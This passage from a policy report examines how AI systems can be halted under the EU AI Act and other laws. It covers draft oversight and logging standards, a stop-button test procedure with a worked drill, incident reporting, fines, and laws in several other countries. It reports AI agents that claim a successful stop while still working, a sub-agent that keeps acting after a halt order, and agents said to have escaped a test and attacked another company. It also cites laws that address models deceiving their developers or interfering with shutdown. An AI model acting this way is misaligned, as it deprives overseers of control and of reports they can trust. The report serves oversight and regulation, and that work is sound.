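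Providers of the biometric systems in Annex III need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Makers of Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in the law covering their product, which usually involves an outside body.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A detailed standard would give a vendor that assesses itself less freedom to choose an easy test. The European draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. According to DIN, Germany's standards body, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft applies to every sector.

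Older guides, including those from AESIA and VDE, refer to a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows that the drafters have since divided it into three parts. Part 1 now covers only logging.

DIN publishes the draft's contents list free of charge, and the headings give some idea of what the standard will require. It sells the full draft from €105.20. The experts who write earlier working drafts may not reveal them (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023, *Standard Setting*).

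| Published heading | Reasonable inference | What the heading leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clauses on "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse" | Providers must design for each power | How long an output must remain reversible |
| "Safe state transition" | Providers must plan how the system reaches a safe state | Which states are safe, and whether a halt must reach sub-agents |
| "Reaction timeframe" | People must have enough time to act | How much time is enough |
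| "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" | Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene | What the provider must do instead |
| Measures for "retrospective review", "alert-triggered intervention" and "continuous monitoring" | A person need not approve every action | When later review is enough |

The first inference is the strongest, because those clauses come under the title "Functional requirements". The last is weaker, because the text under any heading could still require prior approval for some actions. None of the headings mentions agents or delegation, and the clauses on the four intervention functions fill only about two pages, so the standard is unlikely to explain in detail how to stop a chain of agents run by several firms.

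AI standards probably won't set many numerical thresholds. Pouget and colleagues do not expect limits like those for lead in food, because AI systems are too diverse and there is too little experience with them. Vendors would still have to set their own thresholds under Article 9.

The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies gather comments and vote on a draft, ran in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. No result appears to be public as of early December. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards requested by the Commission would skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains. Skipping the vote would save time, but comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, so the first edition could include a faulty clause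 on safe states even if commenters had pointed out the fault.

The Commission would still have to cite the standard before providers could rely on it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to assess every requested standard before the standard went to enquiry. If the Commission did so here, it is less likely to refuse to cite the standard later.

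### The logging drafts

More of the draft standard on logging is public. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026) requires logs that let an authority or the provider reconstruct how a system was working and verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If the checking agent is supposed to confirm a halt within a minute and doesn't, the log can record the missing confirmation as an event.

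For irreversible harm, the draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. A candidate might discover only after a year that she missed out on a job because a register search failed. Data protection law limits how long firms may keep personal data, so the vendor would have to justify the longer period.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, gives more technical detail. The draft version in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) groups the events that trigger a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Stop orders and overrides fit naturally under human oversight. The draft also has a clause on monitoring the logging component itself. This matters for a stop control because if the button also shuts down the logging program, there will be no record of actions that finish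 after the halt.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical specification, while the European standard relates that specification to the Act and can carry the presumption of conformity. Neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO lists its standard as in the last stage before publication, and CEN-CENELEC plans to publish prEN 18229-1 in May 2027, about six months before the Annex III rules apply.

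### What AESIA recommends

Providers can already use AESIA's guide, although it predates the 2026 amendments. AESIA prefers prior human approval, but the headings of prEN 18229-3 include no general equivalent. If the final standard follows those headings, a vendor could comply with it while involving people later than AESIA recommends.

AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice them. The provider would build this mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. For example, the recruiting system could give a qualified lawyer a low rank and record whether the officer corrects the rank.

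AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real ones. The EDPS recommends inserting errors regularly wherever this harms neither individuals nor the overseers' work, and recording how quickly and accurately overseers respond. AESIA's approach is safer for candidates, but officers who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual. An employer could get most of the benefit of both approaches by adding invented candidates to the officers' normal queue and making sure they don't affect any real candidate's rank.

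AESIA lists 32 documents that firms can prepare, including manuals that describe how to interrupt the system, but the list does not include a report on whether the interruption worked. AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests, but a firm could prepare every document on the list without ever testing the stop button.

### A test procedure

A useful test has to cover the whole system, including the people who take over when it stops. The vendor and the employer could run it together in eight steps:

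1. Set up a copy of the system with the same agents, permissions and outside connections as the real one, but with invented candidates and mailboxes that the testers control.
2. Write down the pass criteria.
3. Start normal work and have the overseer override some results.
4. Order the stop while delegated tasks are in progress, without warning the staff.
5. Record what reaches the mailboxes, calendars and other outside services.
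6. Run the fallback until staff can do the work without the system.
7. Restart the system, and check that the overrides remain and no cancelled task resumes.
8. Compare the logs with the testers' own records, and sign the report.

Step 5 matters most because agents can report a successful stop while their work continues, as Khan found in common agent software. Testers therefore need evidence that does not come from the agents.

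| Measure | How to count it | Illustrative pass mark for recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to confirmed halt | Until the last agent confirms | Two minutes |
| Share of sub-agents confirmed halted | Out of all the sub-agents that had work, whether or not the vendor had listed them | 100% |
| Actions completed after the order | At the service or person that receives them | None that reaches anyone outside the system |
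| Overrides that took effect | After the system has run again and restarted | 100% |
| Success of the fallback | Urgent work that staff finish on time | Ten applications in two hours |

Neither the Act nor AESIA's guide sets these figures. The provider should base them on the harm that could occur during the delay.

Some systems need different test criteria. A system that answers emergency calls may have to finish the calls in progress, so a safe design would fail a test that forbids any action after the stop order. The provider should instead count callers who lose their connection or wait too long for a person.

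### A drill in which the button works

Suppose the vendor and the employer run this test with 300 invented candidates. The vendor's contract lets the checking agent write to universities when it can't find a degree in a register, and the testers have replaced the universities' addresses with their own mailboxes. The officer overrides 20 rankings and presses the stop button at 10:00.

The orchestrating agent takes three seconds to confirm that it has halted, the messaging sub-agent takes five and the ranking sub-agent takes 40. The checking agent confirms after 90 seconds, and the screen then shows "All agents stopped". The mail server is holding 85 rejection letters and sends none of them.

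However, at 9:50 the checking agent had passed 48 degree checks to another firm's agent, which emailed a university every 30 seconds. That agent had sent 20 emails when the officer pressed the button. Nobody told it to stop, so it sent the other 28, finishing at 10:14.

| Measure | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to confirmed halt | The unlisted agent never confirms | No |
| Share of sub-agents confirmed halted | Three of four (75%) | No |
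| Actions completed after the order | 28 emails to universities | No |
| Overrides that took effect | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Success of the fallback | Ten applications in 80 minutes | Yes |

The stop button worked as the vendor had designed it. If the testers had relied on the vendor's screen, they would have recorded that all three sub-agents had stopped in 90 seconds. If the test had used real candidates, 28 universities would have learned that a former student was applying for a job, and the employer could not have undone the disclosure.

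The vendor could close this gap in its contract with the outside firm. It would then need to repeat the drill, because a contract clause does not show that the order arrives.

If a hidden agent works for 24 minutes in an eight-hour day, a drill at a random moment has a 5% chance of catching it at work, and ten such drills have about a 60% chance of all missing it. Testers should therefore order stops during each kind of delegated task, as well as at random.

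If a control passes 20 out of 20 independent drills under the same conditions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that figure below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. A vendor can automate that many tests of the software, but testing the fallback requires real staff, so the employer will have to rely on far fewer tests.

Test results also go out of date. The EDPS recommends reviewing oversight arrangements whenever the system is updated. A vendor that gives an agent a new tool, or lets it delegate to a new firm, should at least repeat the stop test for that part of the chain.

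### Signs of controls that exist only on paper

An authority or an employer can look for signs that nobody really uses the controls. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a further check.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides in thousands of cases | The system is rarely wrong | Insert known errors and count the corrections |
| Reviews that take a few seconds | Most cases are obvious | Compare the time spent on easy and doubtful cases |
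| Nobody has ever used the stop control | Nothing has required it | Hold an unannounced drill |
| Overrides that later disappear | Someone had a good reason to change them | Find out who changed them and why |
| Every stop shows as instant | The agents stop quickly | Compare the screen with what outside services received |

The meaning of an override rate of zero depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose officers have reviewed 6,000 rankings without overriding any. If 1% of the rankings were wrong and the officers could recognise 60% of the errors, they should have overridden about 36. Zero overrides would then almost certainly mean that they weren't reviewing properly or couldn't act on what they found. If only one ranking in 10,000 was wrong, there would be about a 70% chance of no overrides even if the officers were careful.

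An employer can use known errors to test whether officers make few corrections because the system's rankings are accurate. If the employer adds 20 invented candidates with obvious mistakes in their rankings and the officers correct none, the system's accuracy can't explain the lack of corrections. The employer should then find out whether the officers failed to notice the mistakes, lacked time or were afraid to disagree with the system.

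The EDPS suggests tracking override frequency as a performance indicator, but a higher rate doesn't prove that oversight works, because officers with a target to meet could override rankings at random. It also recommends auditing a sample of the logs, for example 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. In recruitment, checking only the rejections would miss unqualified candidates whom the system wrongly invited to interview.

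## Suspending use and obeying orders from authorities

An officer who notices a fault may stop the recruiting system, but Article 14 does not require it. Other articles of the AI Act place a duty to stop the system on the employer and the vendor, and let authorities give orders if those firms do too little.

### When the deployer must suspend use

Article 26(5), as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay.

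Suspension is the employer's decision to keep the system out of use until someone has dealt with the risk, whereas an officer's stop may last an hour. If the employer restarts the ranking the next morning without finding the fault, that counts only as a stop.

A single error does not normally trigger the duty. The Act takes its definition of "risk" from the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which refers to harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. If the system misreads one CV, the officer can override the result, but a system that marks down every woman who has taken maternity leave would meet that definition.

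Article 26(5) has no exception for systems that are dangerous to switch off. Read literally, it requires a control room whose AI system misjudges emergency calls to suspend the whole system. The better reading is that the control room may first move to a reduced mode in which staff set every priority, because the duty is meant to remove a risk and an abrupt halt could create a larger one. The control room should tell the authority what it has done.

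The Act treats financial institutions as having met their duty to monitor the system if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. The text does not extend this treatment to the duty to suspend use.

### When the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall

If one employer suspends use, the vendor's other customers may still be using the same faulty ranking. Under Article 20 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 20*), a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform with the Act must immediately choose and carry out a suitable response. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers.

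| Response | Effect on new sales | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | They continue with the corrected version | They continue once the provider has corrected them |
| Withdraw | They end | They may continue |
| Disable | None by itself | They no longer work |
| Recall | None by itself | The provider takes them back, takes them out of service or disables their use |

A vendor that runs its software on its own servers can disable it for every customer within minutes. Doing so could be dangerous for a control room in the middle of a call, so the vendor needs a safe state for this kind of halt too.

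The duty can arise before the system has harmed anyone. Suppose the vendor had already sold its system when a drill showed that an unlisted agent kept emailing universities after a stop. The vendor would have reason to think the system did not meet Article 14, and would have to correct the fault for all its customers.

Article 20 is weaker if a system meets every requirement but still presents a risk. The provider must investigate the causes and inform the authority, but the list of corrective actions applies only to systems that do not meet the requirements. An authority would have to order corrective action for a system that does.

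### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. The provider must report it to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused it or was reasonably likely to have done so. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines for reporting, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

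| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A discriminatory ranking would normally fall under the 15-day reporting limit. But draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) reproduces a definition of widespread infringement that covers one operator engaging in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once, if the practice harms or is likely to harm people's collective interests. A vendor whose update discriminates against applicants in three countries could therefore have only two days to report it. The vendor may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

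The deployer must also report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. The draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This restriction could conflict with the duty to correct a fault immediately. The vendor can satisfy both by disabling the ranking, saving a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and telling the authority before it installs a fix.

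Sources give different starting dates for these reports. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the postponed dates for the high-risk rules. In practice, the postponed dates matter, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them do not apply until then. The duties to suspend and correct also start on the postponed dates. An employer using an older system that Article 111 exempts has no duty under the Act to suspend it.

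The Commission had to issue its guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

### What authorities can order

Five articles deal with orders against AI systems.

| Article | Situation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system presents a risk and breaches the Act | The national authority orders correction, withdrawal or recall |
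| 80 | A provider wrongly treated its system as exempt from the high-risk rules | The national authority requires compliance |
| 81 | Another country or the Commission objects to a national measure | The Commission decides whether the measure is justified |
| 82 | A system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | The national authority requires the firm to remove the risk |
| 83 | A formality is missing, such as the technical documentation | The national authority requires the provider to supply it, then restricts or recalls the system if it does not |

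The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the main procedure. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the firm to act by a deadline of at most 15 working days, or a shorter one if the relevant product law requires it. If the firm does too little, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. The measure counts as justified if neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months.

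An order to withdraw a system only ends its supply. Perez points out that a recall order can stop a system already in use, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use". Authorities can address the order to any "relevant operator", which includes deployers as well as providers. An authority that gets no answer from a foreign vendor could therefore turn to the employer using the system.

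Under Article 83, a vendor could face a recall for a formal breach such as having no technical documentation, even if its stop button works. The European Commission's *Article 83* does not list a faulty stop button among these breaches, so an authority would have to deal with that under Article 79.

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some others, including systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists many exceptions to this rule, among them Annex I products and certain Annex III systems. The recruiting vendor rents its model from another firm, so the rule would not put its system under the AI Office.

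### Restricting the model underneath

Under Article 93, the Commission has a separate power to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The article also allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

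Recalling the model could disable every product built on it, including the recruiting vendor's agents. That would be excessive if the fault lay in the vendor's ranking rules. It makes more sense when the model itself is dangerous, for instance because its provider can no longer reliably shut it down. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats that loss of control as a systemic risk. Firms that sign the code promise to withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each firm decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable.

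### One incident, day by day

Suppose a weekend update in 2028 lowers the ranking of women who have taken maternity leave. An officer notices on Monday (day 0), and the employer tells the vendor that morning. The vendor, which has 20 other customers, all in the same country, denies that the system breaches the Act and takes as long as it can.

| Day | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The officer stops the system | None, because Article 14 does not require a stop |
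| 0 | The employer suspends use and informs the vendor, then the authority | Immediately for a serious incident |
| 1 | If the vendor has not answered, the employer prepares to file the incident report itself | 24 hours, under the draft guidance |
| 15 | The vendor files its report | 15 days |
| 22 | The authority takes its first measures and tells the vendor what it plans to order | 7 days for appropriate measures |
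| 36 | The authority orders the vendor to correct or recall the system | Normally at least 10 working days for the vendor to be heard |
| 57 | The vendor's time to comply runs out | 15 working days at most |
| After 57 | The authority restricts or recalls the system itself | No fixed number of days |

The authority may take longer than this timeline allows, since the Act sets no deadline for its evaluation. But it can shorten or skip the hearing in an urgent case, and it can act on the employer's warning without waiting for the vendor's report.

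The employer's own candidates are safe from day 0. But if each of the other 20 employers wrongly rejects 30 women a week, about 4,900 women will have missed interviews by day 57. The vendor may well have broken Article 20 by then, because it had reason to think the ranking unlawful on the first morning. That breach would support a fine, but the women would still have missed their interviews.

### Fines

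National law sets the penalties, within maximums set by the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most duties on firms, including the provider's duties under Article 14 and the deployer's duty to suspend use. Prohibited AI practices carry a higher maximum of €35 million or 7%. Model providers face the lower maximum, and the Commission imposes those fines itself, as the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out.

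For small firms, the maximum is whichever of the two figures is lower. An employer with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of €30 million for failing to suspend use. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million could face at most €300,000 for failing to correct the system. If the vendor disabled the system for two weeks and refunded every customer, it would lose about €385,000. It might therefore not act to avoid the fine alone, but it might act to avoid a recall, lost customers and claims for compensation.

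*Article 75c*, which the 2026 amendments added, lets the AI Office also charge the firms it supervises up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. A daily charge suits a refusal to stop better than a single fine does, because the total grows for as long as the system runs.

Authorities must consider whether a firm reported its own breach and what it did to reduce the harm. An employer that suspends use early therefore has a better case for a small fine.

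### Who decides that the time has come

Perez identifies four actors who can halt a system under the Act: the overseer, the deployer, the provider and the market surveillance authority. Only the last is public. It can order a firm to disable a system, but it has no power to operate the stop control that Article 14 requires, so someone at the firm has to do it.

Giving authorities their own stop button would create other problems. An official in another city would not know whether emergency callers were on the line, and an attacker who broke into the authority's network could halt systems across the country. Perez instead proposes giving authorities emergency power to order cloud companies and others who control the infrastructure to interrupt an agent. The authority would have to give reasons for the order, which would expire unless renewed. This power would help when a vendor refuses to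 act and the employer can't reach the agents that are still running.

His objection to what he calls the "self-judging trigger" is more serious. The employer decides whether it has reason to see a risk, and it monitors the system using instructions that the vendor wrote. The vendor decides whether it has reason to think its own product breaks the law, and each loses money if it decides that it has such a reason.

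Firms decide first whether to stop a system, but an authority can overrule them. "Reason to consider" is an objective standard, so an authority can later find that a firm had reason to act even if its managers were unconvinced. It can also start an evaluation on its own evidence. But most of the harm may happen before an authority acts.

There is a good case for letting employers decide first whether to suspend a system, because they see the fault before any authority does, know what depends on the system and can act within minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them faster than any regulator could have, without knowing where they came from.

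Orders from authorities can also be wrong or too broad. A US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but the government published no specific security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process.

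The Hugging Face case also shows the limits of relying on the provider. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Ideally, any firm that sees a danger could act at once, and an authority would have enough independent information to overrule a firm that fails to act.

The Act provides little of that information. A rejected candidate can complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Perez would let deployers see the provider's test records and report serious incidents to the authority and provider at the same time. If a deployer produced credible evidence of danger, the authority would have to give a reasoned decision by a deadline, which would fill the largest gap in the timeline above.

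Nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped running, so an employer could suspend use, notify everyone correctly and still have a sub-agent searching registers. An authority could address this in individual cases by asking in its order for proof that the system has stopped. The employer's first notice should list which agents have stopped and which have not replied.

### What reported incidents show

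Perez's study of AI incidents offers some evidence on whether the usual problem is that people lack the authority to stop a system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

| Finding | Incidents |
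|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Nothing stopped it | 972 |
| – A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| – A stop was possible but absent | 632 |
| – – Legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| – – Technology was missing | 126 |

Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, caused 76 of the 241 stops, more than anything else did. Agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. Companies that controlled infrastructure cut off 34 systems, and automatic cut-offs built into the systems stopped 32. This supports letting firms decide first whether to stop a system, although firms also left many harmful systems running.

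The count of 972 uses a strict definition of stopping, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm was complete. In one case, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping centre and then resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days, but under Perez's rules the incident still counts as one with no stop.

The database misses many faults that someone stopped early and consists mostly of recent, visible incidents, so the 80% figure isn't a reliable estimate for AI systems in general.

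The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases coded as legal gaps. If those 249 cases are excluded, legal gaps make up 67% of the remaining cases, down from 80%. If they are counted as technical gaps, because no software can reliably screen out such content in advance, the legal share would fall to 41% and the main finding would reverse.

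The models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. They often disagreed about operators that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to do so. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the judgment in five. He has no figure for how often the models agreed on whether the missing element was legal or technical.

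Among agentic systems the pattern is the opposite, with authority missing in five incidents and technology in 30. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the pattern may not mean that firms using agents need better stop controls more than new legal duties. Six cases are too few to tell whether a recruiting system like the vendor's is more likely to lack a working stop or someone with the authority to order one.

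## Checking what laws outside the European Union require

Most AI laws outside the EU do not require that anyone be able to stop a system. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards, international principles and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four, from China, South Korea and California, apply to a service or to a customer's use of a system.

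Perez counted a provision if it let an authority order a halt, required a firm to carry one out, or required a system to be capable of halting. This test is broad in places. California's AI Transparency Act meets it because a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has changed the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

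The figure of seven in forty also depends on which texts were counted. Thirteen are very similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve are standards, principles, pledges or company policies, few of which could bind anyone. Almost half of the other fifteen contain a binding stop requirement.

Perez left out measures against a single user, duties that only require reporting, and laws that ban a type of output, such as deepfakes. He also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas vehicle code, which requires the authorities to suspend, cancel or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe to operate. A firm therefore can't treat the seven as a complete list of laws that could halt its system. The survey also doesn't cover rights to have a person reconsider a decision, so Colorado's new law, which creates such a right, counts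 as having no stop provision.

### Who may stop a system, and when

None of the Asian laws in the survey mentions delegation between agents. The table's last column gives the most natural reading of who each law covers.

| Law | Who may stop | What stops | Trigger | Firms running sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Any central government agency, by request to a firm | The technology or the service | Imminent harm to life or body | Can receive a request themselves |
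| South Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 40 | The Minister of Science and ICT | A violation, which may mean ending the service | A breach of safety duties | Covered if they provide AI products or services |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or a state agency | The system | A serious incident | Covered if they developed part of the system |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | The state AI authority | Systems already in use when the law took effect | A risk of serious harm | Not addressed |
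| China, 2023 generative AI rules | The provider, or regulators | Illegal content, or the whole service | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected violation | Not addressed |
| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI | The provider, or regulators | The service | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected violation | Not addressed |

#### South Korea

Article 60 of the Informatization Act lets the head of any central government agency ask a firm to activate "emergency shutdown". The firm must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the minister can only recommend that firms build a shutdown function. A firm without one could argue that it has good cause to refuse because it can't comply.

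Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no agency is responsible for using it. One advantage of spreading it is that a health ministry may notice a dangerous hospital system before a technology ministry does. But Article 60 does not specify which agency should act, or which firm that agency should ask when several firms run parts of the same system.

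The newer AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026) describes it in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* as the first general AI law in the world to apply in full. It requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign people to manage and oversee the system. High-impact uses include hiring and, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, student assessment in schools.

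As Perez points out, overseeing a system requires that someone be able to stop it, but the Act does not require that ability. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research on implementing it. The minister can order a firm to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* reports that the government plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, and to hold off on fines for at least a year. A recruiting vendor is therefore unlikely to face such an order unless its system does serious harm.

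#### Vietnam

Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws in allocating responsibility for stopping. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government portal's translation, shows that the duties apply at three stages:

- Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee and intervene, and deployers must preserve that ability during use (Article 14).
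- After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority at the same time (Article 12).
- The authority can itself require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary" (Article 12).

An event that only poses a risk of significant harm counts as a serious incident, so the duty can arise before anyone is hurt. The duty also applies to AI systems of every risk level. Vietnamese law would probably require the recruiting vendor to act on the same day it discovered that an update was about to reject thousands of qualified women.

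Article 7(4) prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying the means of human oversight and intervention. The EU AI Act does not expressly ban this. An employer that removed an approval step to process applications faster could break this rule, and the authority would not need to show that the employer had become the provider. The ban applies only to organisations and people, so if an agent disabled its own stop control, the authority would have to rely on the firm's design duties.

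In Vietnam, all systems in use before 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, the authority may have them suspended or shut down if it finds a risk of serious harm. The EU, by contrast, exempts many older systems from Article 14 until their design changes significantly.

The law leaves much of the detail to the government and does not mention a safe state. It gives deployers a financial reason to stop a dangerous system early, because a deployer must normally compensate anyone harmed by a high-risk system, even if it followed every rule. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer.

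#### China

China's rules mainly aim to control information. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the cause, for example by retraining the model. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the whole service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

The 2026 rules on human-like interactive AI, such as companion chatbots, come closer to requiring a safety stop. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. According to Perez, no other law he surveyed even partly specifies what a firm must preserve when it stops a system.

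Suspending a service closes it to users, but background work may continue. If a recruiting service were suspended, for example, candidates could no longer log in, but a sub-agent might still be searching registers.

### Human review in Colorado and the United Kingdom

The Colorado and UK laws let individuals ask for a person to reconsider a decision, but neither gives anyone the power to halt the system that made it.

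In Colorado, the right is due to start on 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a person who suffers an adverse outcome can request "meaningful human review" if an automated tool materially influenced the decision. The law covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
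- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in conducting the review;
- understand the tool's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind its output;
- not default to that output.

The last condition goes further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias but does not forbid them to give in to it. The Colorado right is narrower in other ways, because it arises only on request after an adverse outcome, and the employer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

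Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), what is commercially reasonable depends on factors including the potential harm, cost, technical feasibility and availability of qualified staff. A firm that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

Suppose the recruiting system rejects 5,000 of the 6,000 candidates and 5% of those rejected ask for a review. At six minutes each, the 250 reviews would take 25 hours. An employer would find it hard to show that that much work was unreasonable. If all 5,000 asked, the reviews would take 500 hours, and the employer's argument about cost would be stronger.

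A federal court has temporarily restricted enforcement of this law while a lawsuit by the AI company xAI continues. Even if the state wins, only the attorney general can enforce the right to a review, so a rejected candidate who doesn't get one can't use this law to sue the employer.

The UK had no general AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 of the GDPR. The old article, like the EU's current one, allowed significant decisions based solely on automated processing in only a few cases. The new rules generally allow such decisions if the firm tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

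A decision is solely automated under the UK rules if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The 2025 Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires firms to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. An officer who approved every ranking without reading it would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

The change affects the 5,200 rankings that nobody reads in the earlier example. In the EU, the employer would need one of the exceptions before letting them take effect, but in the UK it could usually do so with an ordinary legal basis for using the data, provided it also put the safeguards in place. The UK employer can therefore automate more freely, but nobody corrects a mistake until the candidate notices it and complains.

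### American bills on shutting down AI models

No US federal law gives an authority a dedicated power to stop a running AI system. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. Neither state's law authorises anyone to halt the model, though two bills would have gone further.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. As Perez explains, the shutdown would have applied to any training still under way, to the model itself and to modified versions that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty would not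 have covered copies that other firms had downloaded and were running, because the developer would not have controlled them.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The federal bill would apply to firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would require them to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

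The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
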